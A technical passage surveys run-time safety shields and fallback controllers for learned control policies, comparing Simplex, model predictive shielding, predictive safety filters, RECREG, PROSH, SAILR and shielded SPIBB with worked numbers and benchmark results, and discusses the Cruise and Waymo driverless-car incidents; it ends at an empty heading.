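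The monitor must also finish in time. If a check takes one second instead of half a second, the car travels another 15 m before the system can respond. Bastani treats an unfinished check as a failed one, which keeps the car safe as long as the fallback can take over on schedule. A slower computer then causes the system to use the fallback more often.

Finally, the fallback has to work throughout the recoverable set. Engineers who tested the brakes only up to 30 m/s cannot include faster states in the set. The monitor and fallback software must also run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original version of this design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the onboard computer crashes and stops the monitor or the fallback, the guarantee no longer holds.

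### Simplex, shields and predictive methods

Several designs use this argument. They differ mainly in how they find the recoverable set and how much of the work they do before the system runs.

The *Simplex architecture* combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the fallback and the decision module are responsible for safety, so the other controller can be designed for performance. Engineers work out the recoverable set in advance, so at run time the module only has to check whether the current state is far enough inside it. A common way to set this margin, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the set by the furthest the state can move in one time step. In the braking example,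 this margin is roughly the extra 15 m.

A fallback can be as simple as a fixed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). More capable fallbacks, such as neural networks, are often too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace the advance proof with checks at run time in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions. Both approaches have drawbacks, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Formulas worked out in advance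 are fast to check but can be very conservative, while run-time verification may not finish in time, in which case the system follows a safe plan it has already stored.

A *shield synthesised from a formal specification* doesn't need a fallback designed by hand. Engineers write the safety requirement in a formal language such as linear temporal logic, which can express rules like "the doors stay closed until the train has stopped". They also supply a model with a finite number of states. An algorithm then works out which actions in each state leave a way to satisfy the requirement whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks or replaces all the others. The drawback is the size of the model. If each quantity takes 100 possible values, a model with four quantities has 100 million states, and one with eight has 10¹⁶. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive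 Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that an early shield of this type was limited to discrete states and actions for this reason. (Galesloot and colleagues build their shield from logged data instead.)

*Model predictive shielding* (MPS), which Bastani introduced, avoids computing the whole recoverable set. At each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by up to N steps of the fallback. MPS allows the action if the simulated system stays safe and reaches a region where the fallback is known to keep it safe indefinitely. For a car, that region could be the states in which it is stopped away from traffic. Engineers then only have to prove that the fallback works in this small region, because the simulation checks the path to it.

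Bastani tested MPS on a cart that must move to the right while keeping a pole upright. The learned policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but almost never safe in runs of 1,000 steps. With the shield, every visited state was safe at both lengths. Bastani also tried a fallback that could balance the pole but not bring it back from further away. The system was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the small region where this fallback worked.

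A *predictive safety filter* computes a new plan at each step instead of simulating a fixed fallback. It looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies all the constraints and ends in a known safe set. The proposed action is safe if such a plan exists from the state it leads to. Otherwise, the system follows the plan it already has. Some versions can also change the proposed action slightly instead of rejecting it. A car with weak brakes could get closer to an obstacle under such a filter than under MPS with a braking fallback, because the plan could steer around it. But the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Bastani notes that early work on one such method, model predictive safety certification, was limited to linear systems, where the problem is manageable.

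| Design | What engineers must supply | Work at each step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified fallback and its recoverable set | Check whether the state is inside the set | The system stays in allowed states |
| Shield from a formal specification | The specification and a finite model | Look up the allowed actions | The system satisfies the specification, if the model is right |
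| Model predictive shielding | A fallback, a small region where it is proved safe, and an accurate simulator | Simulate the action and then the fallback | The system stays safe, if the simulator is right |
| Predictive safety filter | A model, the constraints and a safe final set | Compute a plan | The system satisfies the constraints, if the model is right |

None of these guarantees covers the reward.

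### Learning how good the brakes are

A fixed worst-case model makes the system cautious forever, even if conditions turn out to be good. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the shield become more permissive as it collects measurements. Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. With position x, speed v and braking rate B, the train is in the recoverable set if

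x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

Before the train accelerates at rate A for up to T seconds, the shield checks that it could still stop afterwards:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating, and the last gives its stopping distance from the higher speed. If the inequality fails, the shield makes the train brake. Using proof software, an expert proves once that this rule always keeps the train short of e.

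In the adaptive version, the actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u, where θ and φ are unknown. The proof replaces them with a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. Suppose the commanded braking rate is 8 m/s² and the shield's initial bounds are θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.8. The train is then guaranteed to brake at no less than 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 = 4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 112 m from 30 m/s. If measurements later tighten the bounds to θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.2, the guaranteed rate rises to 7 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 64 m.

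The expert doesn't have to repeat the proof when the bounds change, because the proof covers all their possible values. The framework also requires that tighter bounds never remove a state from the recoverable set. Otherwise a train's state could be reclassified as unsafe just because new measurements tightened the bounds. The measurements are noisy, so a bound can be wrong, and the guarantee therefore holds only with some probability.

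This flexibility takes more preparation. The expert has to supply the equations with their unknown parts, a description of the measurement noise, and rules for turning measurements into bounds, each with its own proof. The guarantee also depends on the equations having the right form. If the brakes fade as they heat up, for example, a constant θ is the wrong model, and more measurements do not correct that.

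### Safe systems that make no progress

A check that the fallback could take over immediately can reject safe actions. For example, a car is approaching a 12 m wide railway crossing at 10 m/s. It must never stop on the tracks, and its fallback brakes to a stop in 10 m. When the car is 12 m away, another half-second at the same speed would bring it to 7 m away, and braking from there would stop it on the tracks. MPS therefore brakes now, and the car stops 2 m before the crossing. It can then never cross, because it would first have to pass through states in which the fallback would stop it on the tracks.

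If the car instead kept driving for 1.5 seconds, it could brake and stop safely on the other side. A method called gatekeeper can find this plan because it tries many times to switch to the fallback, not just the next step. If one works, the learned policy stays in control. The plan remains valid as the car follows it, so the system always has a safe way to continue.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with MPS and with Backup CBF, a method that changes the proposed action as little as possible to stay in the fallback's recoverable set. In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a pocket in the wall. With MPS and Backup CBF, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle came and never reached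 its goal, while with gatekeeper it hid once and then continued to the goal. The original controller controlled the robot for 87.5% of the steps with gatekeeper, 55.3% with MPS and 28.8% with Backup CBF.

Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper allows every action that MPS allows. Gatekeeper's advantage depends on how far ahead it looks, and with a short horizon it behaves almost like MPS. In the hallway it looked up to 10 seconds ahead, so the prediction of the obstacle's movements had to be right for at least that long.

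When MPS rejects an action, the dynamic version by Banerjee and colleagues searches for a short sequence of actions that stays in the recoverable set and makes progress on the task. It uses the original fallback only if the search finds none. In their hardest test, two rotating walls with small openings surrounded the goal. With simple acceleration controls, plain MPS intervened about 240 times per episode and achieved an average return of −0.9, because the fallback kept pushing the agent back out of the first opening. The dynamic version intervened 24 times per episode and achieved an average return of 13.0.

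This version requires an exact model without randomness. Each search took about 0.4 seconds in unoptimised code, and a car at 30 m/s travels 12 m in that time.

### Keeping the ability to reach a goal

If engineers care more about reaching a goal than about avoiding forbidden states, the fallback could be a simple controller that always reaches the goal but wastes time or energy. CALF-Wrapper, introduced in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), combines such a fallback with a learned policy that often earns more reward but may never reach the goal.

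The switching rule uses the learned policy's *critic*, a neural network that estimates the return the policy would achieve from each state. CALF-Wrapper stores a reference value, which starts at the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step outside the goal region, it does the following:

- If the critic's current estimate exceeds the reference value by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts, and the current estimate becomes the new reference value.
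- Otherwise, the learned policy still acts with a probability that shrinks toward zero over time. The user chooses where this probability starts, and it can be as high as 1.
- In all other cases the fallback acts. It also acts inside the goal region.

Suppose the reference value starts at −100 and ν is 5, so an estimate must be at least −95 to pass. An estimate of −98 is too low, and the learned policy acts only if the random draw allows it. If the estimate is −94, the learned policy acts and the reference value rises to −94. The next estimate must then be at least −89 to pass.

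The guarantee holds because the learned policy can act only a finite number of times. Each approval by the critic raises the reference value by at least ν, and the critic's estimates have an upper limit. The random approvals also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. From some point on, only the fallback acts, so if it reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, the combined controller does too.

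It is a strong assumption that the fallback can reach the goal from every state. The recoverable-set argument requires checking that each action leaves the fallback able to cope, while CALF-Wrapper assumes that it does. The assumption is false if, for instance, the learned policy can crash a car, because no fallback can drive a wreck to its destination. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent collisions or other constraint violations. But it needs no model of the system, and each decision took less than 0.3 milliseconds.

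The basic theorem also doesn't limit how long it takes to reach the goal region. In the pendulum experiment below, ν was about 0.0155. If the reference value started at −100 and the upper limit was 0, the critic could approve up to 6,450 steps, but an episode has only 200. A second theorem bounds this time under further assumptions, including a known rate at which the fallback approaches the goal.

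### Results in four simulated environments

Malaniya and colleagues tested CALF-Wrapper on four tasks:

- holding a pendulum upright
- swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it
- steering an underwater vehicle to an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone
- driving a robot to a goal, with a bonus for catching a moving treasure on the way

For each task they saved three versions of the learned policy, with low, middling and high returns. They also tried six settings for how much control the learned policy had. The table shows average returns over 100 runs for Guarded, the setting they recommend, which favours the fallback. The fallback alone and the Guarded combination both reached the goal in every run.

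| Task | Fallback alone | Guarded, weak learned policy | Guarded, middling learned policy | Guarded, strong learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −376 | −258 | −203 |
| Cart and pole | −763 | −614 | −464 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −1,293 | −498 |
| Treasure robot | −30 | −116 | −8 | 33 |

The combination did better than the fallback on all four tasks when the learned policy was strong, but much worse on two of them when it was weak. The underwater vehicle still reached the opening every time with the weak policy, but its return was nearly three times as far below zero as the fallback's.

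The pattern was similar across all six settings. With the strong policies, 23 of the 24 combinations of task and setting had significantly higher returns than the fallback, and nine of these also did significantly better than the learned policy alone. With the weak policies, 15 of the 24 had significantly lower returns than the fallback, and only one had higher returns, by about 1 point on the pendulum. With the middling policies, 11 had higher returns than the fallback and nine had lower returns.

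Settings that gave the learned policy more control often prevented the system from reaching the goal in time. With the weak policy and the most permissive setting, the pendulum reached the goal in only 2% of runs. This is consistent with the theorem. In that setting, the random approvals alone would let the learned policy act for about 1,900 steps on average if the episode continued indefinitely, so the fallback rarely runs for long enough within 200 steps.

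A high return didn't always mean that the system reached the goal. With the strong policy, the second most permissive setting gave the treasure robot an average return of 34.0, slightly above Guarded's 33.3, but the robot ended only 6% of runs at its goal.

In the most cautious setting, where only the critic can approve the learned policy, Malaniya and colleagues added random noise of up to 200 times ν to the critic's estimates. The system still reached the goal in every run, but the treasure robot's average return fell from 23.4 to −22.3 at the highest noise level.

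### Testing for a higher return than the fallback

A policy that stays in the recoverable set or reaches the goal doesn't necessarily earn a higher return than the fallback. A car that repeatedly speeds up and brakes may be as safe as one that drives steadily, but it uses more fuel and wears out its brakes. CALF-Wrapper's critic test doesn't rule this out, because the critic estimates only the learned policy's return. A rising estimate means the learned policy's expected return has improved, but the fallback's may still be higher.

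To guarantee a return at least as high as the fallback's, the monitor needs a second condition, similar to the one that Scholl and colleagues added to Soft-SPIBB. Let V(s) be the fallback's expected return from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a once and using the fallback afterwards. The monitor should approve a only if the next state is certain to be recoverable and

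Q(s,a) ≥ V(s).

Suppose the fallback's return from the current state is 10. A proposed action earns 1 immediately and leads to a recoverable state where the fallback's return is 8. With γ = 0.95, Q(s,a) is 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6. The action is safe, but the monitor should reject it because 8.6 is less than 10.

An induction similar to the one for the first condition shows that the second is also sufficient. Consider a controller that uses the switching rule for n steps and the fallback from then on. For n = 0, it is the fallback. Increasing n by one replaces a fallback action with one that is at least as good when followed by the fallback, so the expected return cannot fall. As n grows, the controller approaches the full switching rule, so with discounting and bounded rewards, the switching rule's expected return is at least as high as the fallback's.

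The monitor has only estimates of Q and V. If the estimated difference can be wrong by up to e, the monitor has to require an estimated gain of at least e. As in the repaired Soft-SPIBB proof, small errors add up over the steps, so accepting any estimated gain above zero could lower the return by up to e/(1 − γ), which is 2 when e = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

This condition, like Scholl and colleagues', can reject good plans that take several steps. For the treasure robot, one step toward the treasure may look like a waste of time if the fallback then turns the robot back toward the goal.

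Engineers can instead test the whole combination against the fallback, as HCPI tests a candidate against a baseline. Logs from the fallback alone are usually not enough, because importance weighting cannot work if the fallback always takes the same action in the same state. They usually have to run both controllers, in a simulator or in the real world, and compute a lower bound on the average gain.

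Malaniya and colleagues' comparisons over 100 shared starting conditions come close to such a test, but their rank-based test doesn't directly bound the average gain. A test based on averages would reject the underwater vehicle's Guarded combination with the weak policy and could accept the one with the strong policy.

Real-world trials of a new controller can be dangerous. A recoverable-set monitor makes them much safer because it can stay active while the learned policy collects data, and its safety guarantee doesn't depend on how well that policy performs.

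## What happens when the fallback controller is weak, learned or unsuited to the situation

The run-time guarantee holds only if engineers have already shown that the fallback works. They can show this for a train's brakes, but for a hopping robot or a car in city traffic they often have no controller that recovers from more than a narrow range of states. Researchers have extended a small verified region with a learned model, trained a fallback by trial and error, or replaced the proof with a learned estimate of future penalties. The guarantee then depends on a component learned from data, which is least reliable early in training.

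### Extending a small safe region with a learned model

The recovery-based shield that Goodall published in February 2026 starts from a linear controller, which pushes the system toward a balance point, such as a pole standing upright, in proportion to how far away it is. Engineers also supply an *invariant set*, a region around the balance point that the system never leaves while this controller acts. The set is usually small, so the shield tries to show that the controller could bring the system back to it from further away.

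To predict the way back, the method learns the system's dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a mean and a variance, with larger variance where there is little data. The shield then makes the same check as model predictive shielding (MPS), except that for each step it predicts an ellipsoid that should contain nearly all the states the system could reach, instead of a single state. Every ellipsoid must lie within the allowed states, and the last one must lie within the invariant set.

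To be 99% confident from simulation that an action's risk is below 0.01%, a shield would need about 46,000 random runs without a failure before every action. The ellipsoids instead come from a formula that treats the possible states at each step as normally distributed. Goodall tested this assumption with 5,000 samples per step. On the tasks with obstacles, the predictions failed the test at each of the last nine steps of a 20-step horizon. The departures from normality were small, but even small ones can matter a lot for a 0.01% limit, which depends on very rare outcomes. The samples also came from the learned model, so the test could not detect errors in the model itself.

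The safety theorem assumes that the model's uncertainty estimate is large enough to cover its errors. This was not true early in training, and the shielded system had some safety violations. By the end of training, it had none on any of the ten tasks. The table shows six of the tasks, with results averaged over five training runs. MPS had the advantage of exact dynamics without noise. PPO-Lag has no shield and learns only from penalties for violations.

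| Task | Return, Goodall's shield | Return, MPS | Return, PPO-Lag | Safe episodes, PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 73.2 | 88% |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 30.7 | 43.2 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 33.4 | 15% |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0% |

Both shields were safe in every episode. Safety did not reduce the return on the mountain car task, but it eliminated most of the return on the cart task.

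The method learns the dynamics, but somebody must already know enough about the system to compute the invariant set. For the hopping robot, Goodall derived the linear controller from the simulator's dynamics. A team with a new physical robot would need measurements or an engineering model to do the same.

### Training the fallback alongside the task policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy, so it doesn't require a controller designed in advance. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The shield allows a proposed action if taking it once and then following the backup policy would keep the risk of a violation below that step's limit.

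An earlier method, Recovery RL, instead estimates the risk as if the task policy and the fallback policy continued to share control. This estimate includes the risk from the task policy's later actions, so an unsafe task policy can make even a harmless action look dangerous. RECREG estimates only whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe, so it can allow more actions as the fallback policy improves.

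RECREG has an exact version for tasks with known transition probabilities, a model-based version that estimates them from counts, and a model-free version that learns the risk of each action directly. One test was a small Pacman game with 8,124 states. The player earns a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food and has to avoid a ghost for up to 100 steps. At least 99% of episodes had to be safe.

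| Method | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| PPO-Lag | 0.978 | 89.1% |
| Ordinary learning, no safety rule | 0.989 | 39.6% |

With known probabilities, RECREG was safe and almost always got the food. The model-based version came close to meeting the safety requirement but hardly ever got the food. The model-free version usually got the food, but the ghost caught the player in about one episode in ten, over ten times the permitted rate. PPO-Lag was about as safe as the model-free version and had a higher return. These results are from the end of training, so they exclude mistakes made during it. On smaller tasks, the two learned versions mostly met the safety requirement.

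The theory gives little protection at realistic amounts of data. The model-based guarantee requires enough visits to every state-action pair. If the Pacman game's 1% risk is spread evenly over 100 steps, with the 20-step lookahead used in the experiments, the formula in the proof requires more than 100 trillion visits to each pair. The model-free guarantee holds only in the limit, and its proof assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A working shield makes that assumption harder to satisfy because it blocks dangerous actions.

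In the proof, the backup policy's cost estimates also start at zero, so at first no action looks more dangerous than another. The learner has to meet the ghost before it can learn to avoid it. This is acceptable in a game or a simulator, but a hospital or a car company would need to train the backup policy in simulation first. The safety of the real system would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

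Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version for camera images, in which neural networks replace the tables. In one navigation task, adding the shield to the learning algorithm reduced the share of steps with a violation from 5.6% to 0.5%, but also reduced the return from 22.2 to 17.3. In a harder task, violations fell from 18.8% of steps to 2.1% and the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9. An episode has 1,000 steps, so the shielded robot still had about 5 violations per episode in the first task and 21 in the second.

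### Keeping expected cost within a budget

Some safety requirements limit a total instead of forbidding an event. For example, a robot might be allowed an average of 10 seconds in a hazardous area per run. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the system a budget for expected future cost and updates it after every step. A neural network called the backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action.

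If a proposed action would exceed the budget, the shield chooses at random between it and the action that the critic considers safest. Suppose the remaining budget is 5, the proposed action has an expected future cost of 8, and the safest action has an expected future cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes each action with probability ½, so the expected cost is 5.

Such a guarantee applies to the average over many runs. In an example from the paper, one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has a reward and cost of 0, and the budget for average cost is 0.5. The best permitted policy takes the first action half the time. If a cost of 1 represents a crash, half the runs end in a crash, so this kind of budget suits wear or energy use better than collisions.

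The guarantee also depends on the critic. Let Δ be its largest error for any state and action, and γ_c the discount factor for costs. The paper's discussion of this assumption gives the permitted excess over the budget as

γ_c Δ / (1 − γ_c).

With Δ = 0.01 and γ_c = 0.99, this is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 allows almost one unit of extra expected cost. As in the earlier bounds, the error can recur at every step.

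The bound in the paper's main safety theorem is 1.98, twice as large. Each budget update subtracts the critic's estimate for the action just taken and adds its estimate for the new state. Each estimate can be wrong by Δ, and the two errors can add up.

In the experiments, γ_c was 0.995 and the budget was 10 on most tasks. An error Δ of 0.025 would then permit 2 × 0.995 × 0.025 / 0.005 = 9.95 units of extra cost, almost doubling the budget. Δ is the largest error over all states, and a continuous task has infinitely many, so nobody can measure it for a neural network on such a task.

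Exploration adds to the cost during training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on the cost for a system that sometimes acts outside the shield. If it does so in 1% of steps, with a maximum cost of 1 per step and a γ_c of 0.99, the bound permits about 50 extra units of cost. They suggest offsetting this by starting with a smaller budget, but a budget of 10 cannot be reduced by 50.

Measured costs were much lower than these worst cases. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran PROSH three times on each of six simulated tasks. It stayed within budget throughout training on two tasks with running or hopping robots. On two tasks where a robot drives in circles, it did so only after an initial period. On the hardest task, steering a car-like robot to a goal past hazards, the average cost was within budget, but the average plus one standard deviation was not. A more cautious method, PPO-Saute,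 stayed within budget on that task but earned almost no reward.

### Comparing each action with the fallback's action

A fixed risk limit works badly in states that are already dangerous. If even the fallback has a 10% chance of crashing, a 1% limit can block alternatives that are equally safe or safer. SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, 2021) instead compares the proposed action with the fallback's action.

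Let C(s,a) be the expected future cost of taking action a once in state s and following the fallback afterwards, and let b be the action the fallback would take now. SAILR intervenes if

C(s,a) − C(s,b) > η,

where η is the permitted extra cost per action. This resembles the return test for fallback controllers, Q(s,a) ≥ V(s), with costs in place of rewards and some room for loss.

Suppose risk is the probability of a crash and η is 0.5 percentage points. If the fallback's risk is 10% and the proposed action's is 10.3%, SAILR allows the action. If the risks are 0.1% and 0.9%, it intervenes, although a fixed limit of 1% would allow the action.

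If the cost estimates are exact, the rule also limits the total loss relative to the fallback to η/(1 − γ), because the permitted losses add up just as errors do in the return test. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005, the limit is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of crash risk. To keep the total within one point, η has to be at most 0.0001. Errors in the cost estimates add to the total in the same way.

SAILR can therefore certify that a system is nearly as safe as its fallback, which is useful only if the fallback is safe enough. If the fallback crashes in 20% of runs, the combined system may crash about as often.

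### When the fallback can recover only from nearby

The hopping robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for moving forward. With Goodall's shield, it scored exactly 1,000 in episodes of 1,000 steps. The linear controller had taken over from the learned policy at every step, so the robot stayed upright but received no reward for moving forward.

The shield stayed within the risk limit guaranteed by its theorem, 0.01% per step or at most 10% per episode, and no episode was unsafe. But hopping takes a robot away from its balance point, and there was no proof that the controller could bring it back. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on the quality of the fallback and the size of its invariant set, and that finding large enough sets for such robots is an open problem.

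With a slightly larger recoverable set, a system may keep switching between controllers without finishing its task. For example, suppose a robot's fallback can hold it within 2 m of the centre of a room and can bring it back at 0.5 m per step. With a lookahead of 10 steps, the shield can approve actions only up to 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7 m from the centre. If the goal is 10 m away, the learned policy drives the robot out to 7 m, the fallback brings it back, and the cycle repeats, so the robot never breaks a safety rule but also never reaches the goal.

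This may be why MPS was always safe but earned about zero on the three obstacle tasks in the first table, though Goodall doesn't analyse the cause. Making the fallback keep control for a minimum time reduces the switching, but the imaginary robot still can't get past 7 m. A lookahead of 20 steps would let it reach 12 m if the predictions were still accurate that far ahead. Longer checks are also slower. In Goodall's timing tests on the cart task, choosing an action took 0.7 seconds with a lookahead of 5 steps and 6.5 seconds with 100.

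### Policies that rely on the shield

A shield can also keep the learned policy from becoming safe. Suppose the policy proposes driving through a red light at full speed, the shield brakes, and the car later reaches its destination. If the learning algorithm attributes this outcome to the proposed action, the policy learns to propose full speed at red lights.

Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a task policy can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high expected rewards. To prevent this, their training rule gives every rejected action a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative, as their proof assumes. If all the rewards were negative, rejected actions would have the highest value, so engineers would first have to add a constant that makes the rewards nonnegative.

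SAILR ends the training episode with a penalty whenever the fallback intervenes, so the policy learns to avoid interventions. Wagener and colleagues found that the trained policy could run safely without the fallback. But Goodall's policies were still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, even though they received no reward after the first unsafe step of a simulated run.

A learned policy's reliance on the shield doesn't weaken the guarantee while the shield is working, since the proof holds for any learned policy. But if the policy never learned to brake, the system will not brake when a fault disables the monitor. Engineers can measure this reliance by running the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off. They can also count interventions during normal operation, because a policy that still frequently triggers the shield has not learned the safety rule.

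### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

Even a well-tested fallback can do harm in a situation its designers left out or its software fails to recognise. When a driverless car cannot continue, it usually stops where it is or pulls over. The industry calls the intended result a *minimal risk condition*.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, said the car travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) while trying to pull over.

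Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. The company said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and commanded the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise changed the software to keep cars stationary after similar collisions.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. A recoverable-set monitor relies on accurate perception, so it could also have approved the manoeuvre if the software had missed the pedestrian.

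The car had also stopped before it began to pull over. A system with several fallbacks therefore needs a check before it switches between them, just as it does before a learned policy acts. After a collision with a person, the car should stay still until it has good evidence that the person is clear of it, because blocking traffic for a few minutes does far less harm than driving over somebody.

### Stopping in the street during a power cut

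On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers at its peak and turned off many traffic lights. Driverless Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo announced an update that would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

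Such a system can fail quickly. In a hypothetical example, ten people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, the cars rarely wait long. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one has to wait 15 minutes. Stopping to ask is therefore a reasonable fallback for one car on a normal day, but a poor one when hundreds of cars have the same problem.

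A safety check that considers each car separately would miss this, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anything. Most of the harm falls on other people, such as bus passengers or patients waiting for an ambulance. Impact measures that treat doing nothing as harmless have a similar problem. Engineers would have to test the fallback with the whole fleet using it at once and with remote staff overloaded or out of contact. They could also require a car to wait before the intersection instead of inside it, or to find a parking space while it still can.

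Staying still would have protected the pedestrian under the Cruise car, but it was the wrong response for Waymo cars blocking an intersection. A self-driving car therefore has to choose a fallback that fits the situation, and it may have to do so when its software has already misunderstood what is happening, as in the Cruise collision.

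## Restricting an unsafe baseline before improving on it

An SPI guarantee offers little assurance of safety if the baseline is dangerous, because a policy certified as no worse than a harmful sliding scale may cause just as many dangerous lows. Where records are scarce, SPIBB copies the baseline's doses, including dangerous ones.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) scores each objective separately and requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on every one. This would stop a policy from accepting more frequent dangerous lows to improve average glucose, but the policy could still cause lows as often as the baseline does.

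Other methods use an absolute limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common approach that caps the expected cost and keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the records. If that earlier policy is dangerous, the two requirements can conflict. The algorithm in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) allows a baseline that breaks the constraints. It alternates between raising the return, moving closer to the baseline, and moving back to a policy that satisfies the constraints.

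In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues published a method that first removes the dangerous actions from the baseline and then improves on what is left.

### From records to a restricted baseline

The method needs the records, a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and the possible next states for each action. It has five steps:

1. From the counts, compute an interval for the probability of each possible transition. The result is an *interval MDP*, a model with a range for each probability instead of a single number.
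2. For each action in each state, compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state.
3. Forbid every action whose worst-case failure probability is not below a limit θ. The remaining actions form the shield.
4. Take the probability that the baseline gives to forbidden actions and divide it equally among the allowed ones. This gives the *restricted baseline*.
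5. Run SPIBB with the restricted baseline, treating forbidden actions like actions with too few records.

The margin in step 1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For an action with N records in a state, it is

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ),

where δ_T is the overall error probability divided by the number of possible transitions in the model. With an overall error of 0.1 and 200 transitions, δ_T is 0.0005. After 20 visits, the margin is √(8.29/40), or about 0.46. If 2 of the 20 visits ended in a dangerous low, its true probability could be anywhere from just above 0 to 0.56. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes 415 visits.

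(Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on a smoothed frequency, which pulls small samples toward equal probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the unsmoothed frequency, so the stated confidence is only approximate.)

In step 2, target states have a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0. Every other state has the value of its best action, and an action's value is the lowest expected value of the next state that the probability intervals allow. Suppose a dose leads to dangerously low glucose with probability 0.02 to 0.12, to the target range with probability 0.45 to 0.65, and to high glucose, which has a value of 0.95, with probability 0.30 to 0.50. In the worst case, these probabilities are 0.12, 0.45 and 0.43. The action's value is then 0.45 + 0.43 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, so its worst-case failure probability is about 14%.

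The table shows the remaining steps for one invented state, with θ = 20% and N∧ = 5. Only the largest dose can lead directly to a dangerous low. It has four records, so its margin is above 1 and its worst case is certain failure. Of the two well-tested doses, four units has the higher estimated value.

| Dose | Records | Worst-case failure | Baseline | Restricted baseline | Ordinary SPIBB | Shielded SPIBB |
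|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 units | 8 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 units | 6 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 8 units | 4 | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The largest dose appears in few records, so ordinary SPIBB keeps it and the shield forbids it. With so little data, the shield relies mostly on the list of possible transitions, so it allows actions that cannot lead to an unsafe outcome and forbids almost all of those that can.

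### Results on four benchmarks

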